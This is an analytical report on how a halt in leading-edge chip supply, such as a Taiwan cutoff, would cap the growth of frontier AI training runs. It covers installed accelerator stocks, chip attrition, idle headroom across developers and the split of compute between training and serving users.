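# How a cutoff of leading-edge chips would change the size and growth of frontier AI training runs

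## What a chip cutoff stops and what it leaves in place

A leading-edge cutoff is a hypothetical sudden and lasting halt in the supply of chips made with the most advanced production processes. Companies train frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, by running tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips together for weeks or months. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of them, and most of its plants are in Taiwan, which China claims. A war, a blockade or a large earthquake could stop deliveries, but the chips already running in data centres elsewhere would keep working.

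Training runs could still grow after chip deliveries end, though only up to a point, by drawing on more of the chips that already exist. No developer comes close to using them all. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving its users combined. A single training run uses even less.

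### Accelerators and where they come from

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for doing many simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in training a neural network. The main examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Their speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Because the chips differ a good deal in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by its specifications, count as 2.3 million H100e. Performance on real workloads can differ from the specifications.

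Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may well exist, because data on closed models have been limited since early 2025. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold.

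An accelerator needs a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, as well as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the die and memory into one unit. Current designs use dies from processes that the industry calls 3 to 5 nanometres, although Yadav and Reason note in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre that these names reflect marketing more than the measured size of anything on the chip. TSMC makes the dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

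For a cutoff, the relevant figure is the share of chips physically made in Taiwan, and Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts that at about 90 percent for the most advanced logic chips. Counting its production in all countries, TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's advanced-node fabrication, by Epoch AI's estimate, and makes nearly all AI chips. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including older processes, is lower, at a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported by Focus Taiwan.

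Some production exists outside Taiwan, but it is incomplete. TSMC's chief financial officer said in a July 2026 interview that yields at the company's first Arizona plant were "as good as" those in Taiwan. A second plant there was about to receive its equipment, but work on the site's first advanced packaging plant was only preparatory, according to The Business Times' *TSMC expects ‘strong, multi-year’ demand for AI chips as it ramps up*. Until the packaging plant opens, dies made in Arizona have to be sent back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, as Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* notes. The same essay says Samsung and Intel might become alternatives for the large chip designers but are not yet. Taiwan's economy minister thinks the United States is unlikely ever to match the island's capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). Huawei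 is the one large designer outside this system. Its Ascend chips come from a separate Chinese manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

Because of where the plants are, a cutoff could take two forms. In a *Taiwan cutoff*, all chip production and packaging on the island stops and plants elsewhere carry on. TSMC's Arizona plants, Samsung and Intel could still make advanced dies, but the industry would have to find another way to package them. In a *full cutoff*, leading-edge output stops everywhere, which might follow from a wider war, the loss of a shared supplier such as ASML, or an international agreement. Only older processes, of roughly 7 nanometres and above, would continue.

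After either event, the number of working chips would keep rising for the first few months as buyers installed chips they had already received. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its first use in a data centre. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and a one-quarter lag would mean that about 16 million of those were in operation.

### The size of a single run

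The compute of a training run is the product of five quantities:

C = S × s × p × u × t

S is the installed stock of all delivered and usable accelerators, in H100e. Lowercase s is the share of that stock the run uses. p is the peak speed of one H100, about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision. Utilisation, u, is the fraction of peak speed the run achieves, and t is the run's duration in seconds.

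Some invented numbers show the scale. Suppose that the stock is 5 million H100e and the largest run uses 2 percent of it, or 100,000. At a utilisation of 35 percent and a duration of 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the run comes to

5,000,000 × 0.02 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is close to the estimate for Grok 4.

A cutoff acts on S, the chip stock, which is the only term that could otherwise keep multiplying year after year. A developer can still raise the other terms, but only so far. The share and the utilisation cannot exceed 1. Duration has no hard limit, but a company that trains one model for five years will see its rivals release several in that time.

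Growth in the world's stock of AI chips was the largest contributor to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and its separate work finds that the duration of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Multiplying the two gives 4.2, which accounts for most of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. The figures cover different periods, so the split is rough. The remaining growth, about 1.2-fold a year, would have to come from runs using a larger share of the stock, better utilisation and lower numerical precision.

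### From compute to capability

What a larger run is worth depends on how capability responds to compute. The usual simplification is logarithmic:

K = a + b log C

Here K is some measure of capability, b is the gain from each step up in the logarithm of compute, and a stands for everything else, above all the quality of the algorithms and the data. Multiply the compute by some factor H, and the result is

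a + b log (H × C) = a + b log C + b log H.

A one-time increase in compute by a factor H raises capability, K, by b log H. If compute instead grows by a factor g every year, K rises by b log g every year. Steady growth in K therefore requires exponential growth in compute.

Recent history is compatible with this but only weakly supports it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, while training compute grew exponentially. Algorithms and data also improved over that period, and any of the three could have produced the linear rise. The index rose by only 6 points a year for models without the step-by-step "reasoning" training that arrived in 2024, and steady fivefold growth in training compute does not explain the difference. The logarithmic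 form is therefore an assumption here, and it needs to be tested separately with the algorithms held fixed.

After a cutoff, researchers could still find ways to get more out of each operation, which would raise *a* in the formula. A common way to account for these gains is *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. That multiplier might grow more slowly with a frozen chip stock, because finding better algorithms also takes compute.

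### Level effects and growth effects

The difference between a single gain of b log H and a yearly gain of b log g corresponds to the distinction in economics between a *level effect* and a *growth effect*. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, a country that starts saving a larger share of its income builds more machines and grows faster for some years. But more machines then wear out, and each extra one adds less to output than the last, so growth eventually returns to its old rate, with output on a higher path. This is a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate, and it requires something that keeps improving, which in Solow's model is technology.

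The share of the stock that a run uses acts much like the saving rate. In the invented world above, compute grows fivefold a year and the largest run uses 2 percent of the chips. If the leading developer, several developers together, or a government gathers half of the world's stock for one run after a cutoff, that run can be 25 times as large as the record, because it uses 50 percent of the chips instead of 2 percent. The *headroom factor* is this ratio of the largest possible run on the existing stock to the largest run so far.

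Twenty-five sounds like a great deal. On the old trend it is two years' worth, because 5 × 5 = 25. In general,

years of trend growth = log H / log g,

and after those years the growth ends. Without the cutoff, compute in this example would have risen 3,125-fold in five years. With it, compute rises 25-fold and stays there. Under the logarithmic premise, capability five years on (algorithms aside) stands where the trend would have put it after two, and it falls another year behind with every year that passes.

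Because the calculation uses logarithms, errors in its inputs change the answer only modestly. If the true growth rate were fourfold or sixfold a year, the ends of Epoch AI's interval, the same headroom would last 2.3 or 1.8 years. An error of a factor of two in the headroom itself, which is easy to make when nobody publishes the inputs, shifts the answer by about five months. Similarly, a team that doubled the utilisation of its chips, a remarkable feat, would extend the old trend by about five months.

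Observers could easily mistake a level effect for a growth effect while it was happening. Gathering half of the world's accelerators for one run could take years because of the contracts, cabling and politics involved. If it took six years, the record run would grow by about 70 percent a year, and a chart of training compute would show slower but apparently healthy growth until the chips ran out.

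### Three things that can happen to the stock

So far we have assumed that the stock stays constant after the cutoff, which is one of three cases. People who discuss a "halt" or a "slowdown" in chips do not always make clear which case they mean. In what follows, S₀ is the stock at the start, F is the flow (the computing power of new accelerators added in a year), and d is attrition (the share of the stock lost to permanent failure each year).

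| Case | Stock after t years | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant flow | S₀ + F × t | 1.67 | 3.00 | 4.33 |
| Zero flow | S₀ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Zero flow with attrition | S₀ × (1 − d)^t | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The numbers are multiples of the starting stock. The constant-flow numbers are based on a stock that tripled in the previous year, as Epoch AI estimates for 2025, which makes that year's deliveries two-thirds of the starting stock. The 5 percent attrition rate is invented.

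With a constant flow, factories deliver the same amount of computing power each year. The total stock still grows, but each addition is a smaller share of it, so growth slows from 67 percent in the first year to 40 percent in the second and 29 percent in the third. Five years of these deliveries produce a little less growth than one year of the earlier trend, when training compute increased fivefold annually.

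Of the three cases, this is the only one to which a May 2026 remark by Epoch AI applies. Discussing what would happen if AI companies could no longer increase their spending, it noted that "flat compute capex can still grow the compute stock for years". That is right, and flat spending would grow the stock faster than a constant flow would, because performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023. If that continued, five years of flat spending would leave a stock about 14 times the original, compared with 4.3 times for a constant flow. But Epoch AI was describing a situation in which money is limited and the factories are still running. In a cutoff, companies may have plenty of money but no leading-edge chips to spend it on, and the yearly improvement in new chips, which has depended partly on denser leading-edge processes, would largely stop as well.

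In the invented example, no new chips arrive, so the stock would stay flat without attrition, and training runs could grow only as far as the other terms allow. Attrition of 5 percent a year would shrink the stock by 23 percent in five years, a loss equal to about two months of growth at the old trend. At 20 percent a year, two-thirds of the chips would be gone after five years, a loss of about eight months of growth. Attrition matters more the longer the cutoff lasts, because it is the only process here with no natural end.

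A full cutoff is the zero-flow case with attrition, apart from whatever older processes can contribute. A Taiwan cutoff falls somewhere between that and the constant flow, with a small F from the surviving plants and the same losses:

next year's stock = (1 − d) × this year's stock + F

Under this rule the stock moves towards F / d, the size at which failures equal deliveries. It grows if F is larger than d × S₀ and shrinks if F is smaller. At the invented failure rate of 5 percent a year, plants outside Taiwan would have to supply 5 percent of the stock each year to keep it level, which is about one-thirteenth of what the world's factories delivered in the year before the cutoff.

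## The installed stock of AI chips and how fast it would wear out

No public register lists the world's AI accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, working one chip family at a time from company accounts, analysts' reports and a few direct statements by chipmakers. The estimate covers chips sold since 2022, including any that have not yet been switched on or no longer work. Working out what a cutoff would leave requires correcting for both groups.

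### How Epoch AI counts the chips

For Nvidia, the largest seller, the method is a division. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for computing products, uses the company's remarks on earnings calls to split it among chip models, and divides each part by an average price:

chips sold = revenue × the model's share of revenue / average price

The price per chip is uncertain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimated that the revenue was closer to $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. Epoch AI used average prices of about $26,000 to $31,000, depending on the year, and estimated 4.3 million chips.

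By contrast, the model undercounts the newer Blackwell chips, giving 2.54 million up to October 2025 compared with Huang's figure of 3 million. Each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the difference could be more than a million H100e. Offset against the surplus of Hoppers, the net error would be a little under a million H100e, or about 5 percent of the total.

Google publishes no count of its TPUs, which it buys through the chip designer Broadcom. Epoch AI therefore infers the number from estimates of what Google paid Broadcom (roughly $12 billion in 2025), what each chip cost to make, and Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $5,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $12,500 at a 60 percent margin. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, who disagree widely. Its best estimate for 2025 is 800,000 Ascend chips. The US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000,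 but that may cover only chips made entirely in China.

Past corrections give a sense of how uncertain these estimates are. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the researchers raised their estimate of TPU computing power by 36 percent but their estimate of the number of chips by only 5 percent, because they now believed that Google had moved to faster TPUs sooner. In March they cut their estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure. Each correction equaled about 4 or 5 percent of the world total, and the two happened to go in opposite directions.

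Most of Epoch AI's estimates for single chips and quarters have 90 percent intervals that reach about 1.5 times above and below the middle value. The total should be somewhat more certain than its parts, unless they all share the same error about prices. The total leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's accelerators and those of several start-ups, which Epoch AI thinks amount to less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. Even if the total were wrong by a factor of 1.5, the error would equal only three months of growth at the old trend of fivefold a year.

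### The stock in 2026

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, during the first rush after ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July.

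The cumulative count rose from about 16 million to 20 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, so that quarter's sales were about 4 million. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, or about 26 percent a quarter, the four quarters of 2026 would add about 5, 6.3, 8 and 10 million. That would bring the total to roughly 39 million by the end of September and 49 million by the end of the year.

Two later figures are consistent with this extrapolation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, a quarter of the 8 million extrapolated here. That share is plausible because TPUs made up about a fifth of sales a year earlier and have since grown fast. The same series puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, close to the 2.5-fold rise from 16 to 39 million here.

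### Generations and owners

Most of this computing power is very new. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates for each chip family, including the later correction to the Trainium2 estimate. The Nvidia and Google figures stop around the end of October 2025, so the total is about 17 million H100e and understates Blackwell's share at the end of the year.

| Chip family | Millions of H100e sold | Share |
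|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 6.4 | 37% |
| Nvidia Hopper | 4.6 | 27% |
| Google TPU | 3.1 | 18% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.1 | 7% |
| AMD Instinct | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.7 | 4% |
| Nvidia Ampere | 0.3 | 2% |

After only about a year on sale, Blackwell chips already make up more of the stock than three years of Hopper sales. Ampere, the generation that includes the A100, which developers used to train many models before 2023, makes up almost none of it. All chips sold before 2024 account for less than a tenth. A developer who wanted to use most of the stock for one run would therefore rely mainly on two Nvidia generations and Google's TPUs. By late 2026, Hoppers would fall to about an eighth of the stock, even if all of them still worked.

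Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest operators of cloud data centres or "hyperscalers", owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the world total, or 5 million H100e, and Meta about a tenth, which leaves roughly a third for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together.

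The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents its chips on long-term contracts and keeps them for several years. An owner who wanted to gather chips for one giant training run would have to wait for such contracts to end or pay the renters to end them early. Still, pooling most of the world's accelerators would need the consent of only a handful of companies.

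### The largest sites

The chips are far less concentrated by location. In August 2024, the largest site was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100e. By Epoch AI's count, the size of the largest site has since doubled about every seven months, and the lead has passed between sites of Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. At the end of 2025, the largest site was a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic, with 470,000 H100e.

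That was 3 percent of the 16 million H100e then in operation, assuming a one-quarter lag. The ten largest sites in Epoch AI's data together held about 2.6 million H100e, or one-sixth of the total. By November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) data centre, with 1.5 million H100e by Epoch AI's estimate. That was just under 4 percent of the total if about 39 million H100e were in operation by then.

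Single sites are therefore growing somewhat faster than the world's stock, but a training run confined to the largest building could still use only one in 25 of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI expects larger sites, with 2 million H100e at Google's Goodnight site in October 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. But these projections assume that the chips arrive. After a cutoff, the builders would have to take accelerators from other sites or leave the new halls partly empty.

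### Chips still on their way

On the day of a cutoff, some chips already sold would still be in transit, at server makers, or in data centers without power. Installing them would increase the usable stock by an amount that depends on the lag between sale and operation. If the lag is one quarter, about 4 million of the H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running, and installing them would raise the usable stock by 25 percent. If the lag is two quarters, Epoch AI puts the operating stock at about 12 million H100e, and installing the rest would raise it by 67 percent.

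CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI servers, reported in May 2025 that about three months passed between the delivery of its hardware and the first income from it. By late 2025 it described the gap as weeks. This direct evidence favours the shorter lag. But Nvidia can book revenue when it sells to a server maker, well before a data centre takes delivery, so the time between recorded sale and first use may be longer than the installation time. Amazon's count of Trainium2 chips is also ambiguous, though less so, because the company said the chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already in use.

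The percentages would be much the same in late 2026, because they depend on how fast sales grow and very little on the size of the stock. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, a one-quarter lag means that chips equal to about 26 percent of the installed stock are still to come, and a two-quarter lag raises that to about 58 percent. These chips would provide a one-time increase, equal to between two and four months of growth at the fivefold-a-year trend.

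### Interruptions and permanent failures

Large clusters break down often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that one training run on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta traced 148 of the stops to faulty GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator that Nvidia makes) and another 72 to the memory attached to them.

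A training run can be interrupted without the permanent loss of a chip. Thousands of chips work in step, so a fault in one halts the whole job. Engineers restart it from a saved copy, often with a spare server in place of the suspect one, and the suspect chip may return to service after a reset or repair. The run loses training time, but a chip counts toward attrition only if it never returns to service.

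The Llama 3 log still gives a rough upper estimate of attrition. If each of the 220 GPU and memory faults had destroyed one chip, Meta would have lost 1.3 percent of its chips in 54 days, or about 9 percent a year. The true figure for that cluster was probably lower, since some of the faults must have cleared, but the estimate leaves out chips that failed slowly or between jobs. It also comes from a young, heavily used cluster of one chip generation, and a chip in its fifth year may fail at quite a different rate. The estimate may not apply to Blackwell chips either, because Nvidia sells most of them in racks of 72, a design that was not yet on sale when Meta trained Llama 3.

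Evidence on service life initially seems to suggest faster losses. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia data-centre chip at 3 to 6 years, but calls the exact figures for AI hardware "a matter of controversy". An average life of 4 years would mean attrition of 25 percent a year.

Much of the difference between 9 and 25 percent probably comes from owners who remove chips that still work. A data centre has limited power and space, and newer chips get more out of both. According to specifications listed by Epoch AI, an A100 supplies about 0.32 H100e and draws up to 400 watts, while a B200, the first large-selling Blackwell chip, supplies 2.5 H100e for 1,200 watts. The B200 therefore does about 2.7 times as much per watt, which gives an owner short of power good reason to replace A100s that still work. That reason would disappear if owners could no longer buy B200s. Lifespans measured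 in a growing market therefore understate how long chips would stay in service after a cutoff, but nobody can say by how much until owners have had reason to keep a large fleet running for as long as possible.

### Five years without deliveries

If a constant share of the surviving chips fails in each short interval, the stock declines exponentially:

S(t) = S₀ × e^(−dt)

Here d is the yearly attrition rate, and for small d the result is nearly the same as multiplying by (1 − d) every year. The low rate in the table, 3 percent, is based on the assumption that about a third of the Llama 3 faults were permanent, and the middle rate, 9 percent, on the assumption that all of them were. The high rate, 25 percent, corresponds to an average life of 4 years.

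| Yearly attrition | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | What remains of 20 million H100e after 5 years | Trend growth lost in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 91% | 86% | 17.2 million | 1 month |
| 9% | 91% | 76% | 64% | 12.8 million | 3 months |
| 25% | 78% | 47% | 29% | 5.7 million | 9 months |

The last column converts the loss into months of growth on the fivefold trend in training compute. Even at the high failure rate, five years of failures would undo only nine months of earlier growth.

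Chips still awaiting installation would offset attrition for a time. Suppose that 16 million H100e are running at the cutoff and another 4 million are waiting to be installed. Those 4 million would add 25 percent to the running stock, enough to offset about two and a half years of attrition at 9 percent a year (ln 1.25 / 0.09 ≈ 2.5). They would offset more than seven years of attrition at 3 percent, but less than one year at 25 percent. With a two-quarter installation lag and a reserve equal to 67 percent of the running stock, the stock would take almost six years to fall back to its starting level in the middle case of 9 percent attrition.

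A weakness of the exponential form is that it ignores aging, so a five-year-old accelerator is as likely to survive the next month as a new one. Real hardware tends to fail early, from manufacturing faults, or late, from wear. Because the stock is so young, many of the late failures could happen at about the same time. In the extreme case, every chip would work perfectly until it failed at exactly six years old. About two-thirds of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was less than a year old at that date. Five years after a cutoff then, two-thirds of the stock would still be working, much as in the middle row of the table, but a year later none would be. If every chip instead failed at exactly four years old, about nine-tenths of the stock would remain after two years, two-thirds after three and none after four.

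Actual chip failures should follow a pattern between steady decay and this cliff. Low failure rates in the first two or three years after a cutoff, while the fleet is young, would be a poor guide to the fourth or fifth, and an operator who relied on them could badly underestimate later failures.

### Why growth hides the losses

Epoch AI leaves depreciation out of its totals because it considers the effect negligible, since the world adds computing power far faster than it loses it. In 2025 the stock rose from about 6.7 million to 20 million H100 equivalents. Attrition of 9 percent would have removed 0.6 million from the opening stock, while new sales added 13.3 million.

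The same point holds more generally. If yearly sales, F, have grown for a long time at a continuous rate g, and a share d of the stock fails each year, the stock settles at

S = F / (g + d)

and grows at the rate g. Sales growth of 2.5-fold a year means g = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. Raising d from zero to 0.09 makes the stock about 9 percent smaller at any given date, but it still multiplies by 2.5 every year. Even at 25 percent attrition the stock would be only about a fifth smaller. While factories are delivering at this pace, failures lower the level of the stock and leave its growth rate untouched.

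Age explains much of this. When sales multiply by 2.5 a year, the chips sold four years ago equal less than 3 percent of current sales, so the oldest and least reliable hardware is always a small share of the total. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in Nvidia's earlier history, where a generation of chips tended to make up less than half of cumulative computing power by about four years after its launch.

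Once sales stop, F is zero and the stock's growth rate becomes −d. The attrition rate d, which Epoch AI could reasonably ignore, now determines whether three-quarters of the stock remains after ten years (at 3 percent a year) or less than a tenth (at 25 percent). The starting total of 20 million also needs a small correction because it includes chips that have already failed. By the formula, about 18 million would still be working at 9 percent attrition and 16 million at 25 percent. Both figures are within the uncertainty of the count.

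### Repair, spare parts and postponed retirement

If owners could not buy replacements, they would have reason to strip broken servers for parts to repair others. Doing this well could keep many more servers running.

H100s are commonly installed eight to a server. If a server became useless when a single chip failed, then at 9 percent annual attrition only about 3 percent of servers, or e^(−8 × 0.45), would still work after five years, although 64 percent of the chips would. Technicians could keep nearly 64 percent of the servers complete by moving the working chips into as few servers as possible. This example overstates the loss, because many jobs can run on a server with seven working chips. But the figures in the table depend on competent salvage, and without it the usable stock could shrink much faster than the chips themselves fail.

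Blackwell systems may be harder to salvage. Nvidia builds most of them from modules that join two accelerators to one CPU. If a workshop had to discard the whole module when one accelerator died, e^(−2 × 0.45), or 41 percent, of modules would be left after five years at 9 percent annual attrition. A workshop able to replace one chip on the module could raise that share towards 64 percent. Few owners would pay for such delicate work while they could buy new modules, but after a cutoff it could become an industry.

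Keeping AI servers running would also depend on the supply of other parts. Makers of fans, pumps, power supplies and cables could continue production, since these parts do not need leading-edge chips. Host processors and network chips would be harder to replace because many come from the same advanced production lines as the accelerators. Dead AI servers would supply some of these chips, and the world's much larger fleet of ordinary servers might supply more. Operators could also run chips at lower speeds and temperatures, which generally lengthens their life but reduces their computing power.

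Keeping old chips in use longer would help least in the first years. The Ampere chips, which owners might otherwise have scrapped first, make up about 2 percent of the total. Keeping them also adds nothing to Epoch AI's figure of 20 million, which already counts every chip sold since 2022 as still in use. The benefit would come later in the decade, when owners would normally have replaced Hoppers and then Blackwells with faster chips.

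## Dividing a fixed stock between serving users, experiments and training

After a cutoff, a developer could enlarge its next training run by taking chips from other work. Most of the world's accelerators are used for other work, much of which has little to do with frontier models. The table lists the five developers with the most computing power, using December 2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

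| Developer | Millions of H100e | 90% interval | Share of 16 million in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the chips in operation. With the longer, two-quarter installation lag, the share would be closer to half.

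OpenAI's figure is among the firmest because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI arrived at 1.64 million chips by converting that capacity into a chip count and checking the result against OpenAI's reported cloud spending. The Anthropic estimate rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors. The Google and Meta estimates are difficult because they depend on how each company divides its chips internally, and Epoch AI calls its range for Meta "vibe-sy".

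### Who has the rest

Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Some of that half runs Google's Gemini models for businesses, and outside customers, including Anthropic, rent the rest. Roughly half of Meta's chips run recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Compute use beyond these two companies is less clear, but Epoch AI thinks the likely users are smaller developers, firms that serve freely downloadable models, and makers of models for images, sound, biology and robots.

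A developer that wanted these chips would have to outbid or displace users who value them. Meta's recommenders support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. Cloud customers' long contracts can also be hard to break. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that about 80 percent of at least $518 billion in Anthropic's planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Such contracts would help a developer keep its current chips after a cutoff, but they would also keep it from getting chips that other customers have under contract.

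Some of the chips that run a developer's models are also outside its control. In 2025 Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, using chips equal to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI probably could not have used those chips for research.

Companies rent out large blocks of chips when the price is high enough. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a site with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, from its competitor xAI. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025.

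The room for this kind of growth is shrinking even without a cutoff. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading developers together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. The leaders could therefore gain much less from chips held by others after a cutoff in 2029 than after one in 2026.

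### How one developer uses its chips

Final training runs, the ones that produce released models, take up a small part of a developer's compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated the cost of these runs at three companies by converting each model's training operations into chip-hours and then into dollars. At OpenAI, they came to 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers with far smaller budgets. MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain.

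The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the computation was probably somewhat higher than their share of the spending.

In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference. If final training runs still took a tenth of the R&D compute, they used 5 percent of OpenAI's compute, or roughly 0.5 percent of the world's, averaged over the year. If OpenAI had used all of that compute for a single 100-day run, the run would have occupied about 18 percent of the company's chips and 2 percent of the world's.

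On these figures, OpenAI could put ten times as much compute into final runs if it stopped all experiments, and twenty times as much if it also stopped serving customers. At the old trend of fivefold growth a year, those increases are equal to 1.4 and 1.9 years of growth. They are upper limits, because a company would soon have no new ideas to train without experiments and no income without customers.

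More recently, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of this, and serving free users at most 7 percent. At least 66 percent, or $5.93 billion, went to training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its models. Anthropic does not disclose how much of that went to final training runs.

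### Why reinforcement learning blurs the division

These categories are less distinct than they appear in the accounts, because part of training is the same work as serving. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict existing text, and the chips process long passages at once. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to problems, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the computing goes into writing the answers.

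A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips have to read the model's weights from memory for each one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights taking up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds whether the rack is writing one answer or hundreds. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the rack has to handle about 870 requests together before its arithmetic speed becomes the limit. With fewer requests, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time while data is read from memory.

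Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning (at most about 20 percent) than for pretraining (15 to 35 percent). A developer that spends more of a run on reinforcement learning therefore gets fewer operations out of the same chips. If average utilisation fell from 35 to 10 percent, the run's training compute would shrink 3.5-fold, a loss of about nine months of trend growth, although the extra reinforcement learning might well make the model better.

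The overlap also makes it easier to move chips between uses. A rack used to serve customers in the afternoon could generate practice answers for reinforcement learning at night. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Its researchers' own use of Claude counts as research in the accounts, even when the chips do the same work they would do for a customer. This kind of use can grow very fast. Epoch AI found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

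### Choosing between training and time of use

A developer can improve a model's answers by training it more or by letting it compute for longer on each question. Extra training improves every answer the model gives, while longer computation improves only the answer at hand, so training is the better choice for a heavily used model. A model that will answer only a few hard questions should compute for longer instead.

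A simple model makes this exact. Let T be the compute spent on training (including research), q the compute spent on each answer, n the number of answers, and B the total available:

performance = v log T + w log q, where T + n × q = B

The weights v and w express how much performance responds to each kind of compute. One more unit of training raises performance by v/T. If the developer takes that unit from n answers, each loses 1/n of a unit, and performance falls by w/(n × q). At the best split the gain equals the loss, so

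T / q = (v / w) × n.

The amount of training compute a developer should use, relative to the compute per answer, rises in proportion to traffic. When total compute is fixed, the share going to training stays at v / (v + w) whatever the traffic, and only the compute per answer changes. If traffic tripled, the developer would keep training compute the same and give each answer a third as much compute as before.

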